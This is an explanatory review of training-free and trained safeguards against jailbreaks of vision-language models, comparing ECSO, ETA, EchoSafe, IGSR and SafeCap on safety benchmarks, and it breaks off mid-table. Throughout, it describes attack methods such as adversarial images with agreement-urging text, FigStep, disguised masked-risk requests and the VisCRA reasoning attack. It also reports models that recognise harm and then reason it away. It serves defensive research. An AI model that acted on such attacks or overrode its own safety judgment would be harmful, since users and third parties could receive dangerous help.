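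The hint often made a bigger difference than the description. Added to the question alone, the hint cut Llama 3.1 70B's rate on images of text from 87.6% to 48.8%. However, the hint apparently matched the topic of each attack, which an operator wouldn't know in advance.

Guo and colleagues then put a Llama 3.1 judge in front of two LLaVA-1.5 models and tested the whole pipeline on VLGuard's safe images, paired with harmful and harmless questions. The pipeline balanced safety and helpfulness better than a version of LLaVA fine-tuned for safety. They argue that if an off-the-shelf text model performs this well, good benchmark scores are weak evidence for more elaborate defenses. They don't present the pipeline as a superior defense.

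### What descriptions leave out

A description always leaves out some of the image's detail, and the missing detail may be the dangerous part. *SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on four small Qwen3.5 models before applying its own training. It compared three setups: the model answered directly from the image, the model described the image and then answered while still seeing it, or a text-only model, Qwen3-4B, answered from the description alone. Scores are averages over five safety tests, including MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and VLSBench, and higher scores are safer. The "Base" models have not had instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

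| Model | Image only | Describe first, keep image | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.0 | 50.4 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 51.2 | 42.0 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 38.3 | 40.4 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B-Base | 35.0 | 41.7 | 38.8 |

The two finished assistants gave less safe answers after describing the image, and even less safe ones when the description replaced the image. The loss was largest on masked risk. On VLSBench, Qwen3.5-4B scored 78.1 from the image, 56.4 after describing it, and 45.9 when the text-only model worked from the description. It was also less useful without the image, as its average on six visual tests fell from 56.4 to 46.6 when it had only the description.

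The base models improved, but part of that improvement is illusory. More than half of the 2B base model's gain from describing the image first came from FigStep, where Ma and colleagues found that it often described the image without attempting the task. Such answers count as safe even though the model hasn't recognized any danger.

Ma and colleagues did not test ECSO itself, since they described every image, not only those behind a flagged draft, and added no safety wording. In the description-only condition, a different model also wrote the answer, so some of the drop may reflect that model's weaker refusals. Even so, these results are evidence against the idea that turning an image into text makes a model safer by itself. If a model already responds fairly safely to images, the conversion can remove more safety than it restores.

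ECSO has a further weakness with masked risk, because it describes the image only after the self-check has flagged a draft. If the self-check misses the danger, the user receives the draft unchanged.

A good description also doesn't guarantee a safe answer. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 455 innocent questions whose natural answers would be dangerous in the scene shown. When 12 models, counting Gemini 3 Pro's thinking mode separately, were told to describe the scene before answering, with the image still available, six missed the hazard more often and six less often. Gemini 3 Pro's misses rose from 29.7% to 36.3%, while GPT-5.1's fell from 34.5% to 32.1%.

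In one case, a model noted a container of liquid near an electrical outlet, then suggested using the liquid to clean the socket. It detected the hazard but failed to infer the consequences of its advice. Giving the models a written safety policy for the relevant type of harm helped far more, cutting misses to 9.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 7.7% for GPT-5.1. As with the hints in LLM-Pipeline, this approach requires knowing which policy applies.

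### What descriptions add

Descriptions can also contain harmful content that wasn't in the request. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL a neutral instruction to describe some images, and it produced hateful remarks about a religion in one case and a racially biased account of history in another. The question-aware descriptions in ECSO carry an extra risk because the model reads the harmful question while writing them. In an example from Gou and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 received an adversarial image and a request for hate speech, and wrote the hate speech as its "description".

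The final answer in that example was still a refusal, and ECSO doesn't show its descriptions to the user. But one example can't show how often that happens, and an attacker can try to control the description in any system of this kind. Zhang and colleagues tested this against ECSO on GPT-4o-mini by attaching images chosen to mislead the description step. Attack success on one kind of disguised request rose from 6% to 24%, compared with 78% with no defense. The test had only 50 requests, and the true figure is probably lower because many of the successful attacks produced incomplete, unusable code.

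### Better descriptions

Some later designs try to give the model more information about the image. *DefenSee* (2025) describes a training-free safeguard that extracts the foreground objects, analyzes the most prominent regions, and reads and interprets any text in the picture. The target model then uses this information to look for harm that spans the image and the question.

Other methods train the model, so they are not retraining-free defenses. Gou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on safe answers that ECSO had generated. With no safeguard running, the fine-tuned model gave harmless answers to 81.4% of the combined-image attacks, compared with 86.4% for the original model with ECSO. Adding ECSO to the fine-tuned model raised its rate to 90.1%.

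SafeCap, from August 2026, trains the describing step itself. The target model writes a description followed by an answer, and reinforcement learning rewards both. A judge model scores the answer from 0 to 5 for usefulness (u) and from 0 to 5 for risk (h), and the reward is

answer reward = u × 0.35ʰ

A fully useful answer with no risk gets 5 points. With a risk score of 2, the same answer gets 5 × 0.35², or about 0.6. A useless refusal gets 0 points, so the model can't score well by refusing everything.

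The description receives a reward for detail if it passes a consistency test, and no reward otherwise. In the test, a text-only model answers the question from the description, and a judge checks that this answer agrees with the target model's own answer about whether the situation is dangerous. None of the judges sees the image, so a detailed but false description can still receive a reward. Ma and colleagues looked through the outputs during training and saw no systematic invention of details.

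Training made all four models safer when they described the image first, raising their scores by 3.7 to 19.0 points. The 4B base model improved most, from 40.4 to 59.4, well above the 38.3 it had scored when answering directly from the image. For the finished assistants, training mostly restored the safety they had lost by describing the image. Qwen3.5-4B reached 57.1, almost exactly its untrained score without a description, and Qwen3.5-2B reached 46.0, still below its original 51.2. On masked risk, the trained 4B assistant's VLSBench score was 61.0 when it described first, compared with 78.1 for the untrained model answering directly.

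Ma and colleagues also kept one trained model's descriptions fixed and replaced the text-only model that received them, Qwen3-4B, with the stronger Qwen3-14B. The average safety score rose by 4.7 points, so part of the remaining weakness lies in the text-only model.

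## Can an unsafe draft be caught and rewritten before the user sees it?

An unsafe draft can often be caught and rewritten before the user sees it, at least on the older models that researchers have tested. A method called ETA cut the rate of unsafe answers from 97.5% to 22.5% on a small open model from 2023, under an attack that combined an adversarial image with manipulative text. Catching an unsafe draft seems to be easier than replacing it with a safe one. Under the same attack, an earlier method apparently flagged most of the harmful drafts but replaced them with answers that were just as harmful.

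Either the target model or a separate scorer can check the draft. A model that reviews its own draft needs no extra components, but whatever misled it during writing may also mislead it during review. A separate scorer may avoid this problem, though it often sees less of the request.

### How often models correct themselves

In April 2025, Fang and colleagues measured how often reasoning models recover from unsafe reasoning without a reminder. They gave three open models (R1-Onevision, MM-Eureka-Qwen and Mulberry-Qwen) 1,000 jailbreak requests, 100 on each of ten topics. GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of each reasoning trace and each answer separately from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as unsafe.

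When the trace was unsafe, the answer was also unsafe 90.9% of the time. The paper gives three different figures for how often a safe answer followed an unsafe trace: 16.9% in the abstract, 16.23% in the introduction and 12.4% in the results. None matches the 9.1% that the 90.9% figure implies. The rate is low whichever figure is right, and the scoring may overstate it, because a drop in score from 4 to 3 counts as a correction even though an answer that scores 3 can still be quite harmful.

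Text-only models have a similar weakness. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that they often leave errors in their own output that they would fix in someone else's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average rate of 64.5% for this blind spot across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. These tests covered mistakes in tasks such as mathematics, so they are only indirect evidence about safety. They suggest that models can often find their own errors but need a prompt to do so.

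ECSO prompts the model to judge its draft in a separate step, which LLaVA-1.5-7B did with 95% accuracy in an easy test. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (Weng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model to reflect on its draft. On one disguised-image attack, the share of safe answers rose from below 40% before reflection to over 90% after it.

A safe final answer may not be enough if the user can also read the reasoning trace. *Chain of Risk* (2026) calls unsafe reasoning followed by a safer-looking answer a "leak", and points out that editing only the answer leaves the harmful text exposed. The operator has to hide the trace, check it along with the answer, or correct its steps while the model is writing them, as Ghosal and colleagues do.

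### EchoSafe: lessons from earlier requests

*Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents EchoSafe, which also makes the model review its own work, but after it has answered. EchoSafe saves what the model learns and uses it on later requests.

1. The system turns the request's text and image into one CLIP vector, e.
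2. It retrieves the lessons stored with the three earlier requests whose vectors are closest to e.
3. The target model answers with those lessons in its prompt.
4. The model rereads the image, the request and its answer, and writes a general safety lesson of at most 50 words.
5. The system stores the lesson together with e.

With Q for the request, A for the answer, I for the lesson, M for the memory and π for the model, request number t goes through these steps:

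Aₜ = π(Qₜ, the three closest lessons in Mₜ₋₁)

Iₜ = π(Qₜ, Aₜ)

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ ∪ {(eₜ, Iₜ)}

EchoSafe doesn't catch an unsafe draft before the user sees it. If a user asks for tips on evading taxes and the model gives them, the model may flag the problem when it rereads its answer and store a lesson about concealing income. The first user already has the tips by then, but the next person who asks something similar is more likely to get a refusal.

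EchoSafe's retrieval works much like AdaShield's, except that the operator doesn't have to prepare a pool of attacks. EchoSafe also sets no minimum similarity for retrieval, so it retrieves lessons for harmless requests too. The model writes lessons about both safe and dangerous requests to help it tell them apart.

Zhang, He and colleagues built a benchmark for that distinction, MM-SafetyBench++. They took harmful requests on six topics from MM-SafetyBench, had GPT-5 rewrite each one into a similar but harmless request, and generated more realistic images for both. The twin of the tax evasion request asks about legal ways to pay less tax. If R is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and A the share of harmless ones that it answers, the main score is their harmonic mean:

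contextual correctness rate = 2RA / (R + A)

A model that either answers everything or refuses everything scores 0. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model, averaged over the six topics, with GPT-5-mini as judge. All figures are percentages.

| Defense | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Contextual correctness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 99.9 | 34.0 |
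| ECSO | 27.1 | 99.9 | 41.9 |
| AdaShield | 76.2 | 68.9 | 71.1 |
| EchoSafe | 83.9 | 92.7 | 87.9 |

EchoSafe did better than AdaShield on both halves of the test. ECSO hardly changed the model's behavior, a much weaker effect than Gou and colleagues reported for older models. The choice of model matters here too. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model of similar size, averaged 76.1% with no added defense.

Most of EchoSafe's gain came from having lessons in the prompt rather than from choosing the right ones. With lessons picked at random from the memory, the rate was 80.8%, so about seven-eighths of the improvement remained. But the memory started empty for each topic, so even a random lesson came from the right topic. When Zhang, He and colleagues kept the memory from one topic to the next, scores rose by up to 5.2 points, so lessons on other topics didn't lower them. Storing raw questions and answers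 instead of lessons lowered the rate to 76.9%.

EchoSafe handles harmless requests much worse on MSSBench, where the scene determines whether a request is safe. On the chat questions, it raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on unsafe cases from 14.17% to 82.17% but cut its score on safe cases from 96.67% to 66.17%. On the household-assistant tasks, the safe score fell from 100% to 39.21%, which is too low for a useful assistant. The good balance on MM-SafetyBench++ may therefore not carry over to other settings.

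Zhang, He and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark images are all synthetic and may lack the subtle cues of real scenes, and that the memory adds delay, computation and storage. The test conditions were also favorable, because requests arrived one topic at a time and many were harmful. Ordinary traffic would contain far fewer attacks for the model to learn from. None of the models they defended was trained to write a reasoning trace.

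### ETA: an outside scorer

Ding and colleagues designed ETA, short for "Evaluating Then Aligning", in October 2024. It checks the image and the draft with two separate models and rewrites the draft only if both checks find a problem.

**Scoring the image.** CLIP compares the image, x, with a sentence P saying that the image contains unsafe, pornographic, violent, political, physically harmful, illegal or private content. With C(·) for CLIP's vector, the score is

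S_pre(x) = max(cos(C(x), C(P)), 0)

and ETA flags the image if the score is 0.16 or higher.

The target model writes a draft, Y, as usual. The reward model then gives it a score, S_post(Y), and ETA flags the draft if the score is 0.06 or lower. The reward model can't process images, and it gets a general request for a safe response in place of the user's question. Ding and colleagues replaced the question because many attacks have innocent-looking text, and a refusal to answer an innocent-looking question can score lower than a harmful answer.

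If ETA flags both the image and the draft, it discards the draft and starts a new answer with the fixed phrase "As an AI assistant,". Otherwise, the user gets the draft.

**Choosing each sentence.** The target model writes five candidates for the next sentence, ETA keeps the one with the best score, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. This is called best-of-N selection, here with N = 5. For candidate Oᵢ in position i, the score is

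S = α × max(cos(C(x), C(Oᵢ)), 0) + S_post(O₁ … Oᵢ)

The cosine term rewards sentences that relate to the image, and the reward model scores the whole answer so far. The weight α is 0 for the first sentence and 1/i after that, so relevance counts for less as the answer gets longer.

Suppose one candidate sentence has an image similarity of 0.20 and a reward of 0.10, while another has 0.10 and 0.12. If they are candidates for the second sentence, where α is 0.5, the more relevant one scores higher, at 0.20 versus 0.17. If they are candidates for the tenth sentence, where α is 0.1, the safer one scores higher, at 0.13 versus 0.12.

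The operator must be able to write the start of the model's answer and sample alternatives from there, which not every rented model allows.

### ETA against ECSO

Ding and colleagues compared the two methods on four open models from 2023 and 2024. A guard model classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for two of the four models.

| Test | 7B, no defense | 7B, ECSO | 7B, ETA | 13B, no defense | 13B, ECSO | 13B, ETA |
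|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL (harmful questions about images) | 46.04 | 23.40 | 16.98 | 40.75 | 15.47 | 15.09 |
| MM-SafetyBench, combined images | 40.46 | 15.89 | 15.83 | 41.01 | 13.81 | 11.67 |
| FigStep | 58.60 | 37.40 | 7.80 | 61.60 | 15.00 | 22.60 |
| FigStep with text urging agreement | 62.00 | 59.00 | 22.60 | 66.40 | 37.20 | 20.80 |
| Adversarial image with text urging agreement | 97.50 | 95.00 | 22.50 | 100.00 | 95.00 | 12.50 |

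Both models are versions of LLaVA-1.5. Across four models and five tests, ETA did better in 18 of 20 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. On MM-SafetyBench, the two methods were nearly equal for the 7B model. ETA's clearest advantage was on attacks with added text urging the model to agree. The adversarial-image test's scores are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests it had only 40 items.

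An experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests that ECSO's weaknesses come more from its rewriting than from its self-check, which they partly blame. When they combined ECSO's self-check with ETA's rewriting and reran the adversarial-image test, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers 25.0% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ECSO and 22.5% for ETA. The self-check must therefore have flagged most of the harmful drafts. On InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B, the rate was 32.5% for the combination, 95.0% for ECSO and 25.0% for ETA, so ETA's outside scorers helped, but much less than its rewriting.

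ECSO's rewrite probably failed because it removes the image but leaves the manipulative text in place. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests with no images, adding the same kind of text raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers from 10.77% to 98.85%. ECSO reduced that rate only to 90.19%, while ETA, using the reward model alone, reduced it to 2.31%.

Three newer models from 2024 also improved. For Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which had some safety training on images, unsafe answers on FigStep fell from 41.60% to 8.20%.

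ETA had little effect on ordinary use. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 64.60 on MMBench without it and 64.69 with it. On 96.6% of the questions in SPA-VL's helpfulness test, GPT-4-Turbo rated the answers with ETA at least as helpful as those without it. Many of those were probably ties, because ETA returns the original draft whenever it doesn't find a problem.

Ding and colleagues also report a score based on refusal phrases, but it is a poor measure of ETA's safety. The list of phrases includes "as an AI", which appears in the opening of every rewrite, so every rewrite counts as a refusal whatever follows. The score does show that ETA left at least 53.39% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's drafts unchanged on MM-SafetyBench, because that share of the final answers contained no phrase from the list.

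### Why the opening phrase is not enough

A cautious opening makes a refusal more likely, but the harmful request and the image are still in the prompt and affect every later sentence. Ding and colleagues found that the model often began by declining, then wrote "However" and gave the harmful content anyway.

They measured each part of the rewriting on SPA-VL with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Rewriting method | Unsafe answers (%) | Helpfulness (1–10) |
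|---|---|---|
| None | 46.04 | 7.64 |
| Opening phrase only | 30.94 | 8.25 |
| Sentence selection only | 32.08 | 8.10 |
| Opening phrase and selection for safety | 16.60 | 8.38 |
| Opening phrase and selection for safety and relevance | 16.98 | 8.50 |

The opening and selection each removed about a third of the unsafe answers on their own, and together they removed almost two-thirds. This makes sense because selection can only choose among the sentences the model generates, so it can't help when all five candidates are harmful. The opening makes safe candidates more likely, and selection then keeps the answer from turning harmful later.

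Selection doesn't always prevent the drift. In one example, Ding and colleagues ran the full method with "I cannot" as the opening. The answer began with a refusal to give specific methods for a theft and then described some general ones.

### The price of needing two alarms

ETA rewrites a draft only when both alarms go off, because either one alone can be misleading. In one example, a user shows a picture of a car being used as a weapon and asks how to prevent such crimes. The image looks dangerous, but the draft is harmless and useful, so ETA leaves the draft unchanged.

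Ding and colleagues compared this rule with the alternatives on LLaVA-1.5-7B. False alarms are harmless cases that the check flagged, and TextVQA is a test of reading text in images.

| When ETA rewrites the draft | Unsafe answers on SPA-VL (%) | False alarms (%) | TextVQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 46.04 | – | 58.20 |
| Image flagged | 12.45 | 4.44 | 55.52 |
| Draft flagged | 13.21 | 1.76 | 57.57 |
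| Either flagged | 11.70 | 5.98 | 55.11 |
| Both flagged | 16.98 | 0.34 | 58.15 |

Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful and these rates hold. If ETA rewrites only when both alarms fire, about 17 harmful requests get unsafe answers and about 34 harmless ones get needless rewrites. If it rewrites when either alarm fires, those numbers become about 12 and 592. Requiring both alarms seems reasonable for a general assistant. An operator who worries more about harm could rewrite whenever the draft fails its check, regardless of the other alarm, which gives most of the extra safety with about 174 needless rewrites.

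The 0.16 threshold for images has weaker support. Ding and colleagues showed that the score separates 100 everyday photographs from 100 MM-SafetyBench images. The two sets differ in style as well as danger, so the test doesn't show how well the score distinguishes a dangerous photograph from ordinary ones.

### When the judge is fooled too

A check fails if the judge accepts the same misleading context as the writer. In *Mitigating Safety Context Amnesia in Multimodal Reasoning Models via Intent-Guided Safety Reasoning*, Dong, Cheng and colleagues describe how reasoning models can detect a risky detail in an image and still comply with a harmful request set in an innocent-looking story, because they prioritize the story's coherence. A self-check that uses the same story could easily pass the draft for the same reason.

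ETA's reward model is less exposed to this problem because it isn't given the user's story. But it isn't given the image either, so it may miss advice that is dangerous only in the scene shown. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) reports a similar failure in text-only checkers of reasoning traces, which couldn't recognize a pictured device as restricted utility equipment. It also reports that judges given the image but not the trace tended to accept a final answer that looked safe.

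Requiring both conditions makes masked risk harder to catch. If the image scores below 0.16, ETA passes the draft even when the reward model has flagged it. A photograph of people near a cliff edge could score that low, since it probably doesn't look much like anything on CLIP's list of unsafe content. Ding and colleagues didn't test ETA on a benchmark designed for masked risk, so how well it protects against that risk is unknown.

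With EchoSafe, a mistaken judgment can also affect later requests, because the model may store a lesson that wrongly treats a request as safe and retrieve it when a similar one arrives. Zhang, He and colleagues ran the lessons through a guard model and found about 97% of them safe, but a lesson with no harmful content can still be wrong. On SIUO, a test of masked risk, EchoSafe raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share of safe answers from 31.14% to 58.18%, which still left about four in ten unsafe.

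## Do these safeguards hold on models that reason, and does a separate reading of intent help?

The older safeguards often help reasoning models, but not reliably. In a nine-model comparison from July 2026, AdaShield, ECSO and a third method each made at least one reasoning model less safe on at least one test. A separate reading of the user's intent did better on almost every test, with the largest advantage on masked risk. But when an attack targeted the reasoning itself, one reasoning model scored much worse with this safeguard than without it.

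### Nine models, four safeguards

Dong and colleagues tested nine models. Five write a reasoning trace: Qwen3-VL-Thinking, LLaVA-CoT, MM-EUREKA-InternVL, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking and QVQ-Max. The other four were GPT-4o and the ordinary counterparts of the first three reasoning models (Qwen3-VL-Instruct, Llama 3.2 Vision and InternVL2.5).

AdaShield adds a safety instruction to the prompt, and ECSO replaces the image with a description when the model flags its own draft as unsafe. MLLM-Protector, from 2024, uses one trained model to detect harmful answers and another to rewrite them. The team's own safeguard, Intent-Guided Safety Reasoning (IGSR), infers the user's intent before the target model answers.

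The tests used 1,200 VLSBench requests and the full MM-SafetyBench and HADES sets. GPT-4o judged each response and counted it as safe if it refused or gave a suitable warning. The figures are defense success rates in percent, so higher is safer.

| Test and model | No defense | AdaShield | ECSO | MLLM-Protector | IGSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSBench, Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 29.34 | 54.66 | 42.54 | 27.34 | 77.33 |
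| VLSBench, LLaVA-CoT | 17.34 | 30.67 | 28.67 | 22.12 | 65.34 |
| VLSBench, MM-EUREKA-InternVL | 12.67 | 40.52 | 14.18 | 12.47 | 57.33 |
| VLSBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 32.67 | 52.50 | 42.33 | 14.67 | 74.56 |
| VLSBench, QVQ-Max | 15.33 | 65.33 | 68.67 | 18.18 | 75.25 |
| VLSBench, average of all nine | 26.5 | 52.0 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 71.3 |
| MM-SafetyBench, Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 46.22 | 43.78 | 36.88 | 53.11 | 68.89 |
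| MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA-CoT | 14.67 | 15.78 | 38.44 | 24.44 | 57.33 |
| MM-SafetyBench, MM-EUREKA-InternVL | 25.55 | 25.11 | 29.78 | 51.15 | 61.77 |
| MM-SafetyBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 42.00 | 43.77 | 41.67 | 51.55 | 76.22 |
| MM-SafetyBench, QVQ-Max | 57.33 | 55.11 | 65.78 | 66.55 | 83.78 |
| MM-SafetyBench, average of all nine | 39.4 | 39.9 | 48.5 | 54.5 | 71.1 |
| HADES, average of all nine | 62.1 | 76.7 | 70.5 | 65.6 | 82.3 |

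Which older safeguard works best depends on the test. AdaShield nearly doubled the average on VLSBench but did almost nothing on MM-SafetyBench. MLLM-Protector helped more on MM-SafetyBench than on VLSBench, probably because it checks the answer, and advice that is dangerous only in the scene shown can look harmless as text.

The same safeguard can also help a model on one test and hurt it on another. On MM-SafetyBench, Qwen3-VL-Thinking's rate fell from 46.22% to 36.88% with ECSO and to 43.78% with AdaShield, but both safeguards raised it on VLSBench. Across all nine models and three tests, the older safeguards lowered the rate in 16 of 81 comparisons. Some of these drops are too small to matter, but MLLM-Protector cut Gemini's rate on VLSBench by more than half.

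Reasoning doesn't seem to be what makes these safeguards backfire. ECSO also lowered the safety rate of Qwen3-VL-Instruct, which writes no reasoning trace, from 55.33% to 41.33% on VLSBench and from 62.16% to 51.55% on MM-SafetyBench. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that some newer models are less safe when they work from a description of the image. AdaShield can work well on a reasoning model. In one test by Ghosal and colleagues, only 11.2% of attacks on Vision-R1 succeeded when AdaShield was used.

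Dong and colleagues may not have reproduced the older methods faithfully. They call ECSO "ESCO" and describe it as a set of classifiers and safety templates, which doesn't match Gou and colleagues' method. They also describe AdaShield as filtering and rewriting responses, which the original doesn't do. If they ran what they describe, their results are weak evidence of how the originals perform.

### Reasoning away a visible risk

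Dong and colleagues think reasoning models often identify a risk but then explain it away to fit an innocent-looking request. They call this *safety context amnesia*. In their example, GPT-4o received a picture of a street protest with the word "HATE" in it. It refused when the user openly asked how to incite unrest. But when the user asked for catchy phrases to make a message stand out at a gathering, it noted the word, treated the request as a creative task and provided them.

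They also found evidence in attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the model's processing at each layer. On VLSBench requests, LLaVA-CoT's attention to the dangerous part of the image dropped from a normalized score of 0.55 in layer 4 to 0.18 in layer 32. Qwen3-VL-Thinking's fell from 0.52 to 0.15. LLaVA-CoT's early layers attended to the danger whether or not the request was openly harmful, but its deep layers largely stopped attending to it when the request looked innocent.

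A fall in attention to the image through the layers is weak evidence by itself, because it also happens on harmless tasks. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) tested eight models, including four sizes of Qwen3-VL, on ordinary visual reasoning. Attention to the image peaked early in the answer and in the middle layers, then weakened. Removing the image from the last layers, or partway through the answer, lowered accuracy only slightly.

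The comparison between open and disguised requests is better evidence, but it has a simpler explanation than the model suppressing a danger it recognized. A question about inciting a crowd directs the model to the rioters, while a question about a message directs it to the sign, so the difference could reflect only which part of the image each question is about.

Other studies also give reasons to be cautious about interpreting attention. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that deep layers usually focus on the relevant part of an image even when the answer is wrong. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation, in three small models, between how sharply attention was focused and whether the answer was right.

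Models' written answers are more direct evidence, and they support a mixture of causes. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to masked-risk requests. In 37% of them, the model never mentioned the dangerous detail. In the other 63%, it responded to the detail but raised no safety concern, as when it identified a firearm and then gave advice on swapping its parts. Neither pattern quite matches a model that recognizes a danger and then reasons that it can answer anyway, though this model writes no reasoning trace in which such an argument could appear.

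*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that text-only reasoning models had recognized the harm and then overridden their own judgment in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases it analyzed. For DeepSeek-R1 the share was 93.7%. In 57% to 59% of these overrides, the model decided that a warning was enough and answered anyway, and in 37% to 41% it reinterpreted the request as innocent. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) reports similar behavior for requests with several images, where models put solving the puzzle ahead of safety or voiced a concern and still gave the harmful procedure.

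The explanation is therefore plausible for some failures, but the attention data don't establish it as the main cause. A safeguard that names the danger could help in either case, by pointing out a risk the model missed or reminding it of one it had already recognized.

### How IGSR works

1. A small helper model reads the image and the request. Without answering, it lists a benign intent and a risky intent, with the visual details that support each.
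2. The target model receives the original image and request together with this list. A system prompt tells it to restate both intents.
3. The target model decides whether it can fulfill the request while avoiding the risky intent. If it can't, it refuses and names the risk. Otherwise, it answers.

With I for the image, T for the request, D for the helper, Z for its list and π for the target model, this is

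Z = D(I, T)

y = π(I, T, Z)

For the photograph of bleach and limescale remover, the helper should list cleaning as the benign intent and releasing toxic gas as the risky one. The target model should answer a question about which product is safe on marble, because it can do so without helping anyone mix them, but it should refuse if the user asks how to combine the two for a stronger cleaner.

The helper is a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. Dong and colleagues trained it on 3,881 examples from VLGuard and SPA-VL, including 977 meant to preserve helpfulness. GPT-4o wrote the example lists of intents. Human annotators checked 200 examples and accepted 95.5% of the benign intents and 94.0% of the risky ones. Training took about three hours on four GPUs, and the same helper served every target model.

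IGSR had the highest score in 26 of the 27 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.2 Vision on MM-SafetyBench, where ECSO scored 74.67% and IGSR 50.89%. On average, IGSR beat the best older safeguard by about 19 points on VLSBench, 17 on MM-SafetyBench and 6 on HADES.

The scoring may favor IGSR. Under the judge's rules, a response is unsafe if it fails to identify the risk and answers the request anyway. IGSR makes the target model state the risk, so a response that states the risk and then helps could be scored as a warning. Mao and colleagues found that this kind of response was the most common failure in text-only models.

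### Does the helper need training?

To see how much the training adds, Dong and colleagues replaced the trained helper with an untrained model that was only prompted for the two intents. They compared the versions on two VLSBench categories. The figures are again defense success rates in percent.

| Target model and category | No helper | Prompt-only helper | Trained helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT, self-harm | 30.4 | 75.2 | 92.1 |
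| LLaVA-CoT, violence | 32.1 | 78.4 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking, self-harm | 28.6 | 78.5 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking, violence | 31.5 | 80.2 | 96.8 |
| GPT-4o, self-harm | 62.1 | 90.4 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4o, violence | 65.4 | 92.1 | 99.1 |

The prompt alone gave roughly three-quarters of the improvement, so an operator who can't train a helper can still get much of the benefit. With 776 training examples, the trained helper brought Qwen3-VL-Thinking to 74.5% on self-harm, below the 78.5% from prompting. With 1,552 examples, it reached 89.2%.

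These two categories are easier than the rest. LLaVA-CoT with IGSR scored 65.34% across all six, which implies an average of about 51% on the other four. Prompting may also account for a different share of the improvement on those four.

Na, Jeong and colleagues (2025) also found, in *SIA*, that prompting alone can produce a large gain in safety. In their method, the target model describes the image, infers the user's intent using five worked examples, and then answers based on the image, description and intent. On SIUO, a test of masked risk, the share of safe answers rose from 19.28% to 51.50% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, from 31.14% to 55.69% for Mistral Small 3.2, and from 28.14% to 62.28% for Gemma 3 4B. None of these models was trained to write a reasoning trace.

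ECSO barely changed the SIUO scores, and on MM-SafetyBench's combined images it lowered Gemma's score from 55.95% to 44.64%. Dong and colleagues also found that ECSO can backfire on newer models.

Reading intent accounts for only part of SIA's gain. Adding only the description produced between two-fifths and three-fifths of the gain, and the final prompt also asks for a safe, responsible answer. LLaVA's answers became safer but less useful, with its effectiveness score falling from 92.17 to 77.84. *AMIA* (2025) combines a similar analysis of intent with masking parts of the image, which is meant to disrupt adversarial images.

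### Usefulness and stronger models

IGSR reduced ordinary performance only slightly. GPT-4o scored 63.1 on MM-Vet with no defense, 62.4 with IGSR, 56.8 with MLLM-Protector and 55.4 with AdaShield. Qwen3-VL-Thinking lost 1.4 points with IGSR and Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking lost 1.1. IGSR added about 3.5 seconds per request on GPT-4o.

MM-Vet doesn't measure over-refusal, but Dong and colleagues also used XSTest, which includes harmless text requests that sound dangerous. Scores fell by 0.5 points for Qwen3-VL-Thinking, 2.1 for GPT-4o and 2.5 for Gemini. These small drops suggest that the safeguard adds little over-refusal of such requests, but they don't show how it affects harmless questions with alarming pictures.

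They also tried IGSR on three stronger models from 2025, without running the older safeguards for comparison. The table gives defense success rates in percent before and after adding IGSR.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSBench | 54.33 → 75.25 | 43.66 → 64.50 | 65.66 → 84.33 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 65.33 → 83.78 | 52.40 → 76.50 | 74.73 → 86.44 |
| HADES | 76.67 → 80.33 | 66.67 → 81.66 | 86.00 → 94.67 |

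MM-Vet scores fell by 0.4 points for GPT-5.2, 2.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.8 for Claude Sonnet 4. Stronger models still missed a lot of masked risk, and IGSR caught much of what they missed. But three of the nine scores with IGSR match, to two decimal places, scores that GPT-4o or QVQ-Max got with IGSR on the same test. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, so the exact figures need checking.

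### An attack on the reasoning

VisCRA is a jailbreak that exploits a model's step-by-step reasoning about an image. Dong and colleagues ran it on six MM-SafetyBench categories, using only generated images. IGSR raised the defense success rate in 47 of 54 comparisons across the nine main models, and in all 18 comparisons for the three stronger models. The rate fell in the other seven comparisons, which all involved two of the main models.

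| Category | Qwen3-VL-Thinking, no defense | Qwen3-VL-Thinking, IGSR | InternVL2.5, no defense | InternVL2.5, IGSR |
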